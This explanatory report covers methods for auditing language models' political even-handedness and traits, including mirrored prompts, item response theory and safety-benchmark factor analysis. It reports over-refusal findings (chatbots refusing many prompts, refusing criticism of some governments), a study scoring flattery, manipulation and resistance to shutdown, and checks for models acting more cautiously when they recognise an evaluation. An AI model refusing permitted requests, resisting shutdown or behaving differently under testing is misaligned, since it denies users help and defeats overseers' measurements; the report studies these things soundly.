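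A failed consistency check can support a claim about how a model should behave if everyone involved accepts the relation being tested. For example, people who disagree about bail can agree that a system should not release a suspect because of an extra felony. But consistency checks cannot show that Model A's leaning on assisted dying is acceptable, because a model that always favours legalisation and one that always opposes it could both pass every check.

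## Mirrored prompts and the premise of equal treatment

Mirrored prompts are two requests that are alike except that they favour opposite sides. An auditor can use them to check whether a model that favours legalising assisted dying writes a weaker speech against it than for it. In a report excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Jacob Mchangama and Jordi Calvet-Bademunt found that most of the early chatbots they tested refused more than 40% of the prompts. Anecdotal evidence in the same report suggested that chatbots would often write for one side of an argument but not the other.

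The method resembles the invariance check, except that mirroring a request should change what the model argues but not how well it argues.

### One pair on assisted dying

The auditor begins by writing the two requests. One asks Model A for a three-minute school debate speech arguing that Parliament should legalise assisted dying for terminally ill adults. The other is identical except that it asks for a speech arguing that Parliament should keep the ban. Each request goes into a fresh conversation so that the first speech can't influence the second. Suppose Model A writes two speeches with these features:

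| | Speech for legalisation | Speech for keeping the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 410 words | 390 words |
| Depth | Three arguments, each with an example | Three arguments, one with an example |
| Tone | A committed advocate | A reporter of what "some people feel" |
| Hedging | Mentions one objection and answers it | Opens and closes by noting that many people disagree |
| Refusal | None | None |

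A grader, who may be a person or another model, then compares the speeches using written criteria. If the criteria covered only length and refusal, this pair would pass. It fails on depth, tone and hedging, because the student who opposes legalisation got a worse speech. The auditor repeats the procedure for many pairs and reports the share that the model treated alike:

E = (number of pairs treated alike) / (number of pairs)

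E doesn't show which side each failure hurt. Two models that each fail ten pairs in 100 both score 90%, even if one shortchanges each side five times and the other shortchanges the same side all ten times. If each failure were equally likely to hurt either side, all ten would hurt the same side in only about one in 500 audits. So the auditor should also report how many failures hurt each side. Some pairs will fail by chance, and the auditor can estimate how many by sending the same request twice.

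### Anthropic's 1,350 pairs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its version of the test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and questions about what research supports a position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. The first is even-handedness, which means that both answers are helpful and have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The other two are how often answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses.

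| Model | Even-handedness score | Ran with its maker's system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four as similar. The gap between Claude and GPT-5 is hard to interpret because Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed and GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. The models also ran with different reasoning settings.

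The latest scores are higher. Anthropic's post of 14 October 2026 gives 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a news site run by AI models, checked five Anthropic pages and found no number of pairs, grader or uncertainty interval for that result. Anthropic disclosed more in June about an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5. The system card, a document released with the model, states that the test used the same 1,350 pairs, a Claude grader and the public system prompt.

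If the October test used those pairs too, 99% means about 13 or 14 of them failed. The sampling error would then be roughly half a percentage point either way, if the pairs are independent. It is less certain that the models have improved. In April, according to *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*, Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Opus 4.7 scored 95%. But the June system card mentions a small change in how the test handles unusual output formats, which altered the scores of older models. Only a test of old and new models under the same conditions could show how much of the rise is real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls Opus 5.5 "slightly more even-handed" than Opus 5.

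The Stochastic Parrot also ran 36 pairs of its own with two graders from outside Anthropic. One passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34, and the other passed each model on 35. With so few pairs, the intervals run from 82% to 100%, so the results are compatible with Anthropic's 99% but also with a much lower rate. The site learned more by repeating individual requests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write the Republican version of an email to a neighbour in 7 of 10 attempts, and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. If the true refusal rates were equal, a gap that large would appear about one time in fifty.

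### OpenAI grades answers one at a time

OpenAI's political bias test, published in October 2025, has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. It words the questions on each topic in five ways, from strongly liberal through neutral to strongly conservative. A grader model scores each answer separately for five faults, including presenting a political opinion as the model's own, dismissing the user's view and covering only one side. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that GPT-5 showed less political bias in OpenAI's testing than any of the company's previous models.

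The two designs can score the same answers differently. If a model gives a liberal user a one-sided liberal answer and a conservative user an equally one-sided conservative answer, comparing the pair would show equal treatment, while OpenAI's grader would mark both answers down. But OpenAI has to define what an unbiased answer looks like, whereas a grader comparing a pair can use each answer as the standard for the other. OpenAI's neutral prompts also cover people who ask about a dispute without taking a side, whom a set of only mirrored requests leaves out.

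### When both sides deserve the same treatment

A mirrored-prompt score counts every difference in treatment against the model. But a difference is a fault only if the two sides deserve the same treatment, and testing more pairs cannot establish that they do. Anthropic's guidelines limit the premise of equal treatment by asking Claude to represent several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus", and to be accurate on every topic.

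Assisted dying suits the premise of equal treatment well, because the dispute is largely about values and the government has taken no side. If a public health service's assistant wrote better letters to members of Parliament for one side, the service would be helping that side win a vote on which it is supposed to be neutral. Someone who considers the ban a grave injustice may not think the two sides deserve equal help, but could still accept equal help as a rule for public bodies, since an unequal rule might favour their opponents.

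The premise fails when the evidence strongly favours one side. One of Anthropic's task types asks what research supports a position. Suppose an evaluator applied it to the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. An honest answer could cite little beyond a small study that its journal later retracted. An honest answer to the mirrored request would cite studies of hundreds of thousands of children that found no link. Since the grader looks for evidence of similar strength in both answers, a model that answered both accurately would fail. To pass, it would have to overstate the weak case or leave studies out of the strong one.

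Equal treatment can reasonably mean holding both claims to the same standard of evidence, and a defender of the test could say that the accurate model did this. But the grader cannot check that by comparing the two answers. It needs an answer key that shows what the research found.

The evaluator could also drop such pairs, but would then have to decide which disputes the evidence has settled, and political opponents often disagree about that. The dispute over assisted dying, for example, is partly factual, because each side makes claims about how safeguards have worked in places that allow it. It seems better to separate the requests by what they ask for. Requests for speeches can stay in the mirrored test, because a student in a debate may need the best available case for the weaker side. Questions about what the research shows belong in a test of accuracy.

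### Flyers about ten governments

In July 2026, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* applied the same idea to criticism of governments. Meta funds the Board, and Meta's models were among those tested. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), the Board put seven questions in English to ten commercial models, for a user based in Australia. The questions concerned five places that permit political criticism (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and five that restrict and punish it (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). Constantin's *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (2026) reports that this grouping followed rankings by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom.

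When the Board asked for critical flyers and poems, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of requests about the restrictive ones. For instance, Claude would make a pamphlet criticising Britain's King Charles but not one criticising the king of Thailand.

This study uses the same request aimed at different governments, rather than requests that take opposite sides of one dispute. Its premise is therefore that a person in Australia is as entitled to criticise one king as the other. On that premise, the gap of 20 percentage points is a fault. The risk of prison for handing out a flyer against the Thai king seems a good reason to add a warning, but a poor defence of refusing a user in Brisbane.

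The premise works less well for the Oversight Board's other questions, which asked for the models' opinions. The Board found no significant difference in how often models refused to give an opinion about the two kinds of government. When they did give one, they were more likely to support the permissive governments. Equal treatment would mean supporting the governments of Saudi Arabia and Japan equally often, and many people who value free elections would call that a worse result. The models were also more likely to say that people should not protest against the restrictive governments. This could be deference to those governments or concern for the protesters' safety, and an auditor can't tell which from the refusal and opinion rates. The Board could not determine the causes of its findings either, but it suggested that models might have absorbed biases from their training data, or that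 companies might have weighed their legal risks.

An average over five places on each side can also mislead. If models refused 90% of requests about one restrictive country and 20% about each of the other four, the average would still be 34%. An auditor would want each country's rate before concluding that models treat repressive governments as a group differently.

### Bad pairs, chosen topics and partial graders

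Equal treatment of a badly chosen pair shows little. Almost any model can write two equally funny stories about two politicians, so a set full of easy requests will produce a high score. Lopsided pairs can instead make a model look biased when it isn't. If one request defends a cautious assisted-dying bill with a six-month limit and the other defends forcing treatment on dying patients who refuse it, a model may hedge more on the second because the position is more extreme. Evaluators can reduce this risk by having supporters of each side write their own request and check that the opposing one is equally moderate. They can also vary the strength of the wording, as OpenAI does. Neither remedy helps someone who wants assisted dying with no time limit and rejects both the bill and the ban, because the test includes only two sides.

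The choice of topics matters at least as much. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs include nine for each of 150 topics, and every pair counts equally. A model that failed every pair on one topic and passed all the others would score 99.3%. If that topic were assisted dying, the health service could not tell from the overall score that the model had failed on it. Anthropic acknowledges that its set covers mainly American politics and that a better one might weight topics by their importance to the public.

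The mix of tasks is open to the same objection. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the test's technical documentation, describes the tasks as common ways users might ask for help. Yet Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people who used Claude for the election wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Requests to be told whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American conversations in an earlier week, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). These requests were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures, which voters usually know less about. A test weighted by use would therefore consist mostly of factual questions and give very little weight to the requests where a model's leaning could matter most. No weighting is correct for every purpose, but if an evaluator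 publishes the score for each topic and task, buyers can choose their own weighting.

Graders have leanings too, and one who finds the case for legalisation more convincing may see more depth in a speech arguing for it. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against others and found that it agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgements. Human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because two graders who each passed 95% of pairs at random would agree on about 90% of them, and graders can also agree because they share a leaning.

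Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a disagreement between two graders that affected the results and was largest for Llama 4. GPT-5, one of the graders, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. An auditor can test a grader for a political leaning by taking two equally good speeches, one from each side, and deleting the best example from first one and then the other. A fair grader should notice the damage equally often on both sides. Some researchers avoid relying on one grader's view by asking people from both sides whether they approve of an answer.

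Finally, a model can treat both sides equally badly, by caricaturing both positions or refusing to discuss either. In The Stochastic Parrot's test, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each declined to give a one-word answer to either version of the same question, which is equal treatment whether or not it helps the user. In the Oversight Board's study, models could close the gap in refusal rates, without helping anyone, by refusing 34% of requests about every government.

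Anthropic guards against part of this by requiring both answers to be helpful and by reporting refusals separately. Separate measures are necessary because the main score can miss differences between models. In Anthropic's system card, Sonnet 5 offered opposing perspectives at nearly twice the rate of Sonnet 4.6, but the two models' even-handedness scores were within about a percentage point of each other. A user who wanted a persuasive essay without caveats would notice the change.

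### What the health service could write in its report

Suppose a grader finds that Model A helps both sides equally in 94 of 100 pairs of requests for speeches and letters about assisted dying. The auditors can report that result, name the grader, and say how many of the failures hurt each side. They cannot call Model A neutral on assisted dying, because its replies to people who asked for its view leaned towards legalisation, and a model can have that leaning while writing equally good speeches for both sides.

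To compare Model A with Model B, the auditors would have to use the same pairs, grader and settings for both. They would have to run both models with the system prompt that the health service intends to use, since any difference could otherwise come from the makers' own prompts.

Mirrored prompts are especially useful for testing conformity claims. A US federal memo on buying AI already mentions prompt pairs. A contract could require a model to give equal help with drafting arguments on a list of topics, and set the share of prompt pairs that may fail. The parties would then have agreed before the test that paired prompts on those topics should be treated equally.

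A normative claim needs the same premise, stated openly for each topic. The auditors might write that six failures in 100 are too many because a public health service owes both sides of this debate equal help. A reader who thinks one topic has a right answer can then reject the premise for that topic, remove its pairs and recalculate the score.

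## Latent trait models

A mirrored-prompt score gives every pair of requests equal weight, although some pairs are more informative than others. Questionnaire statements also vary in how informative they are. Almost any model will agree that doctors should relieve a dying patient's pain, so an auditor learns little from that agreement about which way the model leans on assisted dying. The auditor learns much more if the model agrees that any adult, ill or not, should be able to get help to die.

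A latent trait is an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from the pattern of many responses. Item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams, jointly estimates each respondent's position on the trait and how answers to each question depend on that position.

### From answers to a position

The version that AI researchers use most is the two-parameter logistic model:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

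P is the probability that a respondent gives the response the evaluator coded as 1, which in an exam is the correct answer. θ (theta) is the respondent's position on the trait. The item's difficulty, b, is the position at which P is one half, and its discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises around that point. With a = 1, θ = 1 and b = 0, P is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If a were 3, P would be 0.95.

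The formula does not require a correct answer. An auditor can code "agrees" as 1 for statements in favour of legalising assisted dying, and θ then measures how far a model leans towards legalisation. Suppose three such statements have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a = 1, and Model A agrees with the two milder ones but not with the strongest. The probability of that pattern is 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73, or 0.27, at θ = 0 and 0.23 at θ = 2. It peaks at 0.33 when θ is about 0.8, so 0.8 is the estimate. These probabilities are so close that three answers barely narrow θ down, which is why questionnaires need many items. In practice nobody knows a and b beforehand, so software estimates them, along with each model's θ, from the replies of many models.

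The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves every probability unchanged, so evaluators set the zero by convention, usually at the average of the models in the study. A θ of 0.8 therefore puts Model A above the average model, which may not be neutral. If most of the models lean towards legalisation, a neutral one will get a negative score.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, adds that two models with the same accuracy can get different values of θ if their mistakes fall on items with different discrimination. Likewise, if two models each agreed with ten of twenty statements, the one that agreed with the more discriminating statements would score higher. That makes sense if those statements are better signs of the trait, but the score then depends on a theory of the trait as well as on the model's answers.

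In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) applied the method to American politics without an answer key. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social issues, let models reply in free text, and had another model sort the replies into four grades of agreement or "prefer not to answer". They fitted one curve to estimate how readily a model declined to answer, and a second, using only actual answers, to place it between left and right. To calibrate the scale, they trained liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. The unaltered versions often avoided the questions, and a questionnaire that forced them to answer could have recorded this avoidance as a political leaning.

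### Statements that are too mild

On a rising curve, a stronger leaning towards legalisation always makes agreement more likely. This isn't true of a statement such as "Parliament should legalise assisted dying, but only for people with less than six months to live". Someone who wants to keep the ban will reject it, and someone who objects to any time limit may reject it too. The table compares a rising curve (a = 1, b = 0) with a simple peaked curve, exp(−(θ − b)²), with b = 0.

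| Respondent | θ | Chance of agreement, rising curve | Chance of agreement, peaked curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to keep the ban | −2 | 12% | 2% |
| Wants a six-month limit | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Wants no time limit | 2 | 88% | 2% |

The peaked curve comes from an ideal-point model, or unfolding model, in which agreement is most likely when the item lies closest to the respondent. In *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs*, Tay and Ng (2018) compare answering an exam question to clearing a hurdle, and endorsing an opinion to finding a match. More ability always helps a person answer an exam question, but people endorse an opinion to the extent that it matches their own. For opinion items, b therefore measures location rather than difficulty.

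Rising curves became standard for attitudes anyway because they are convenient. As Tay and Ng explain, researchers can leave out the middling statements, reverse the scores for statements at the opposite end, and add up the ratings. For a contested policy, leaving out the middling statements loses much of what an auditor wants to know, since those include statements about compromise bills.

Using the wrong curve can also make one trait look like two. Political moderates tend to agree with statements just to either side of the middle, which weakens the negative correlation between the two ends of the scale. A method that assumes rising curves may then treat the two ends as separate traits. An auditor could report that Model A has separate attitudes to personal choice and to protecting patients, when it holds a moderate position on a single scale.

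Peaked curves also have drawbacks. If Model A rejects the six-month limit, the auditor can't tell from that answer whether the model finds the bill too permissive or too strict, so the questionnaire needs statements along the whole scale. Tay and Ng also describe simulations in which peaked-curve scoring produced spurious effects when applied to data that followed rising curves. Later work suggests that samples of about 2,000 people may avoid the problem, but studies of language models have far fewer unrelated respondents. *Multidimensional Generalized Partial Preference Model for Forced-Choice Items* recommends peaked curves for political attitudes but notes that rising ones are simpler and generally work well for personality.

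### A band with two limits

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues apply a peaked curve to success instead of agreement. Each task has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and a model is likely to succeed if its θ lies between them:

P = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) · σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here σ(x) is the rising curve 1/(1 + exp(−x)), r is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1. The first factor is small when a model has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much.

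The rest of the formula normalises the curve. If the two factors were multiplied with the plain slope a = 1, a model in the exact middle of a band from 0 to 1 would succeed only 39% of the time, just because the band is narrow. A narrow band should limit which positions work without lowering the probability of success at the best one. Dividing by σ(a′r)² raises the peak to 1. The slope a′, which is steeper for narrow bands, keeps the probability at each limit close to one half (between 0.50 and 0.57 when a = 1). If one limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary rising curve.

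Take limits of −2 and 2 with a = 1. Then r = 2, a′ = e^0.5 = 1.65, and the denominator is 0.93.

| θ | Enough of the propensity? | Not too much? | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The formula needs two limits because a task where the propensity is irrelevant and a task that demands exact neutrality both have a midpoint of 0, so the midpoint alone cannot distinguish them.

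Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. For each, they created about 350 multiple-choice items, easy enough that a failure should reflect the propensity and not a lack of ability.

GPT-4.1 set the band for each item using a written rubric with levels from −3 to +3. It was told to identify the option the rubric defined as unbiased, then work down from 0 one level at a time, judging whether an agent at each level would probably still choose that option. The last level at which the answer was yes became the lower limit, and GPT-4.1 found the upper limit by working up from 0 in the same way. One item offered a certain $500, a certain $400 or a 75.2% chance of $515. Its band ran from −1 to +3, because even a very cautious agent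 would probably choose the $500, while one with a strong taste for risk might not. The team then found the θ that best explained each model's successes and failures.

The team told 12 models to adopt each propensity at seven strengths, from −3 to +3. In most cases, the measured θ had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed strength. Exceptions included Nvidia's Nemotron, whose introversion score hardly tracked its instructions (a correlation of 0.12).

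The estimates for models without instructions are less convincing. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion (strongly risk-seeking) with no system prompt, but +1.33 when told to have no preference. GPT-4o's score of −1.34 has a standard error of only 0.02, yet its fit statistic is slightly below zero, so the curve explained GPT-4o's answers no better than a baseline that ignored the propensity. A standard error can be small even when the best position fits badly, because it only shows how much better that position fits than its neighbours.

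### Predicting success on other tasks

The team also tested whether propensities help predict performance. They trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using GPT-4.1's annotations of how much the question demands of 18 capabilities, and then added the propensity bands. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

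The main test had 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text did not answer. A good reply to those was to say so.

| Models' instructions | Capabilities only | With the ultracrepidarianism band |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| Neutral | 0.673 | 0.689 |
| Overreach | 0.670 | 0.689 |

The team repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks that were not designed around a propensity, including law school and civil service exams. When the classifier had to predict results on a benchmark it had not seen, the bands improved AUROC by 0.019 on average and helped for 10 of 12 models. When it had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, indistinguishable from zero. In most comparisons, the bands also predicted results better than their midpoints alone.

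These gains are small but fairly consistent. However, the classifier received the questions' bands, not the models' θ values. The result is therefore good evidence that the annotations capture something about what causes models to make mistakes, but weaker evidence that a θ measured on one set of tasks carries over to another.

### The answer key in the rubric

GPT-4.1 could first identify the unbiased option because the rubric defined one. Few people would object to a rubric that prefers a certain $500 to a certain $400. But suppose the trait is readiness to state a view, from −3 (never) to +3 (without being asked), and a dying woman asks Model A what it would do in her place. Someone who wants the assistant never to take a side might set the band from −3 to 0, while someone who finds that evasive might set it from 0 to 3. If Model A is at θ = 1 and a = 1, it succeeds 14% of the time under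 the first person's rubric and 95% of the time under the second's, although its behavior is the same.

So the model does have an answer key, which is a band based on somebody's idea of success. If the rubric did not define success, GPT-4.1 would have to choose an "unbiased" reply by itself, and an auditor might never notice that it had made a value judgement.

Rubrics do solve two problems with ordinary item response estimates. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which introduced the annotation method, points out that these estimates depend on which respondents took the test and cannot predict results on items outside it. For contested values, the auditor could keep the rubric's levels but drop the notion of success, and annotate only what an agent at each level would probably say. People who disagree about the best reply to the dying woman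 may still agree that "I would apply for it" shows more readiness to state a view than "only you can decide".

### Eight safety benchmarks, three factors

Larger studies have used latent traits to find out how many different things a set of tests measures. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), co-led by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. These benchmarks have answer keys, which give credit for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones or telling the truth. The team fitted a two-parameter logistic model to each benchmark, which gave each language model up to eight θ values.

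They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. This method looks for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

| Factor, as the team named it | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Language models as judges |
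| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-comparison measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

The clearest result is that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, each correlate at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. The first two correlate at 0.89 with each other. A model can therefore raise its average safety score by refusing more requests of every kind. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that any combined score includes a choice about how to value refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones. A regulator who averages the eight benchmarks makes this choice, perhaps unknowingly.

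The other two factors are harder to interpret. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, so grouping it with TruthfulQA under "truthfulness" is odd. The groups also match the scoring methods exactly, so the factors could partly reflect differences between scorers rather than between models. The team describes the factor names as summaries, not necessarily validated constructs, and says its data do not clearly favor two factors or three.

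Three 25-item tests reproduced the models' rankings on the three factors with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, although random sets of 25 items reached 0.67 to 0.90. Item response theory also predicts which answers a model at a given θ should give, so an auditor can spot improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. When researchers told models to be extra cautious in parts of a test, as a model might be if it recognised an evaluation, checking for improbable patterns caught at least 90% of those runs and wrongly flagged 10% of normal ones. The check caught only 35% of runs when the models were more cautious throughout, because they then looked like ordinary models with a different θ. Comparing θ with an earlier measurement caught most of the rest. All these models were following simple instructions, and a model trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch.

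### One factor in 24 models

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, reached a different conclusion. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, such as flattery, manipulation and resistance to shutdown. Many scenarios ran over several turns. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claimed experience at a startup accelerator, and the model passed if it stood by its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 against written criteria.

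Scores on nearly all the behaviours rose and fell together. The first component, a weighted sum of the 37 scores, explained 60.2% of the variance, and the second explained 7.8%. Petrova and Burden compare the first component to the general factor in human intelligence tests and suggest that training one good behaviour may improve others.

They report that self-preservation was the exception, with a weight of −0.11 on the shared component. That weight indicates almost no relationship, though they see a possible tension between self-preservation and the other behaviours. The strongest negative correlation between self-preservation and any other behaviour was −0.26. With 24 models, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.40 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and allowing for the hundreds of correlations in the study would raise that threshold.

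A strong shared component could have several other causes. More capable models may do better at everything, and the component correlated at 0.72 with a general capability index for the 19 models that had one. Kearns found a similar problem in capability research, where hidden factors were often proxies for model size. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that developers may train all these behaviours with similar methods, which would make them move together even if nothing deeper connects them. A judge that forms an overall impression of a model's style could have the same effect. Human raters' scores correlated at 0.84 with the judge's, but they often disagreed about which faults had occurred, reaching only 0.11 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

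The contrast with the UK study comes partly from the measures the researchers chose. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included a benchmark that rewards the opposite of what others reward. Petrova and Burden's criteria instead define a good reply for every scenario, and all 37 scores run from bad to good. Petrova and Burden note that the scenarios mostly reflect Western norms. When values are contested, people don't agree on which end of a scale is good, so a shared component of this kind would show how far models meet one group's standards.

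### Few respondents, and many of them related

AI evaluators tend to have thousands of questions but only a few dozen models, whereas psychologists often test thousands of people on a few dozen questions. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) shows in simulated data that adding questions improves the estimates of the models' θ but does little to improve those of the questions' a and b, because each question still has only as many responses as there are models.

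Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their models into two halves and fitting each half separately. The 25 items that looked steepest in one half kept only 28% of their steepness in the other half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding a statistical assumption that extreme values are unlikely raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Without such a correction, an auditor who builds a short test from the steepest items may be choosing items that only looked steep by chance.

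In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined when such estimates are reliable. They simulated responses under 18,000 conditions based on six well-known benchmarks, so they could compare the estimates with the true values. Classical estimation methods could not handle some of the largest benchmarks. Faster methods could, but they gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Real models' abilities often form clusters instead, with a few strong models far ahead of many weak ones.

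Models are also related to each other in ways that randomly chosen people are not, because developers release several sizes of one model and others retrain copies of it. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed about 1,000 models from a public leaderboard and found only 869 distinct ones, which came from 50 combinations of family and size. The paper treats this as harmless for estimating item difficulty with so many models, but warns that it inflates any statistic that counts models. Difficulties estimated from two random halves of the models had a correlation of 0.99. However, members of one family can land in both halves, so this agreement doesn't guarantee that the difficulties will hold for a new family.

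A standard formula from survey research gives a sense of the loss. If n respondents come in groups of size m, and members of a group correlate at ρ, they carry roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent respondents. Petrova and Burden's 24 models came from nine developers, or about 2.7 models each. If models from the same developer correlated at 0.5, the 24 would be worth about 13 unrelated ones, and the team used them to study how 37 behaviours relate.

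Wachter and colleagues' study of political leaning is the most extreme example of the problem. To meet a rule of thumb of five respondents per item, they collected 105 replies to each statement from each of six models and counted these as 630 respondents. Repeated replies measure how much one model's answers vary, not how models in general differ, so the sample is closer to six respondents than to 630, and those six models came from only two families.

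### Model A on the scale

Suppose auditors fit a peaked curve to the replies of Model A and 60 other models to 80 statements about assisted dying. Suppose also that the curve predicts replies to statements the auditors held back, and that the estimates barely change when they leave out any one developer's models. The auditors can then make a descriptive claim such as "Model A's replies to these statements fit a position close to a six-month limit". Naming the statements nearest to Model A is better than reporting θ alone, because the zero of θ depends on the other 60 models. A good fit does not show that the position is a view about assisted dying, since response bias can also produce an orderly pattern.

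Latent trait models are best suited to comparing respondents, because they can place them on one scale even if each responded to different statements. Uncertainty in the estimates can still make a comparison inconclusive. If Model A is at 0.8 and Model B at 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.3, the gap of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.42, so the data are compatible with no difference. The statements must also measure the trait in the same way for both models. If Model B's developer trained it to reject anything that mentions suicide, statements containing the word will misplace Model B on the scale. Auditors should check whether its position changes when they drop those statements.

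A limit on θ is an unreliable basis for a conformity claim because a model's θ depends on which other models are used to fit the scale. Suppose the health service's contract requires a θ below 0.5. If the auditors refit the scale with newer models whose average θ is 0.5 higher, Model A's θ falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and it passes, although its replies haven't changed. To prevent this, the contract would have to fix the statements and their a and b values in advance, or set the limit as a share of replies.

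If the claim is normative, the auditors can report how far Model A is from any range the health service proposes, but a better-fitting curve would not help them choose the range.

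## Whether trait scores reflect traits

Psychologists have questionnaires for personality, moral values and attitudes to risk, and many researchers now give them to language models. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) assume that models pick up something like psychological traits from the text of many human authors, and that these traits may influence what the models write. If that is right, an auditor could learn a lot about Model A from a few hundred quick questions. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) note that such scores already inform claims about governance, although psychologists developed and validated the questionnaires for people.

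Before trusting such a score, the auditor needs a way to separate the trait from response bias.

### Two respondents who both score 4

The standard tool is the reverse-keyed item. On a test of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreeing with it raises the score, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreeing with it lowers the score. An anxious person will agree with the first and disagree with the second, while a respondent who agrees with everything will agree with both.

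Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write this as an equation for respondent i's answer to item j:

xᵢⱼ = m + kⱼ(θᵢ − m) + bᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The sign kⱼ is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. θᵢ is the trait, bᵢ is the response bias and εᵢⱼ is noise. The trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, whereas the bias pushes them all the same way. If F is a respondent's average answer to the forward items and R the average answer to the reverse items, then apart from noise

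F = θ + b and R = 2m − θ + b

Solving for the two unknowns gives

θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m

| Respondent | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias | Score on a forward-only test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | 4 | 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 |
| Has the trait | 4 | 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 4 |

A test with only forward-keyed items gives both respondents a 4, although the first is exactly in the middle on the trait and scores higher only because of a bias toward agreeing. Testers normally flip the answers to reverse-keyed items before averaging, so that a high score always means more of the trait. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the final score is θ + (1 − 2p)b, where θ is the respondent's trait level and b is the bias toward agreeing. The bias cancels when p is one half. With any other mix, some bias remains, and its size and direction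 depend partly on which items the tester chose.

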